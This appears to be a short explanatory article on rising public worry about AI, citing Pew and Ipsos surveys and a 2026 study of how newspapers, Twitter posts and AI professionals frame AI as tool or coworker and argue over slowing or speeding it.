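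Americans have grown more worried about AI despite years of optimistic speeches. The Pew Research Center found that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 50% in 2025. Pew also reported in April 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of the public. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited, and those in Europe and North America more nervous.

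*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) offers some clues about why a message may only partly succeed. The study analysed about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts, published between 2018 and mid-2024, and included interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. It examines "frames", the simple patterns people use to make sense of something complicated, and finds three main arguments: whether AI should follow rules written by experts or learn from data, whether it is a tool or something like a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up.

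People combine ways of describing AI to suit their purposes. In one example from Anthis and colleagues, an entrepreneur links AI chips with a new industrial revolution, as Huang does, while a critic links the same chips with environmental damage or uncontrolled machines. People also drop details when they repeat a message. If someone says that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation, investors may remember only that it is coming. Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

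Some professionals distrust both the promises and the warnings about AI. One told Anthis and colleagues that calling AI a coworker was more "a marketing ploy" than a reasonable description, and admitted to losing interest at words like "catastrophic". But the researchers found their interviewees through LinkedIn and did not measure how different descriptions of AI change opinions. Nobody yet knows how much of the public's worry comes from executives' warnings rather than from news reports, science fiction or people's own use of chatbots.
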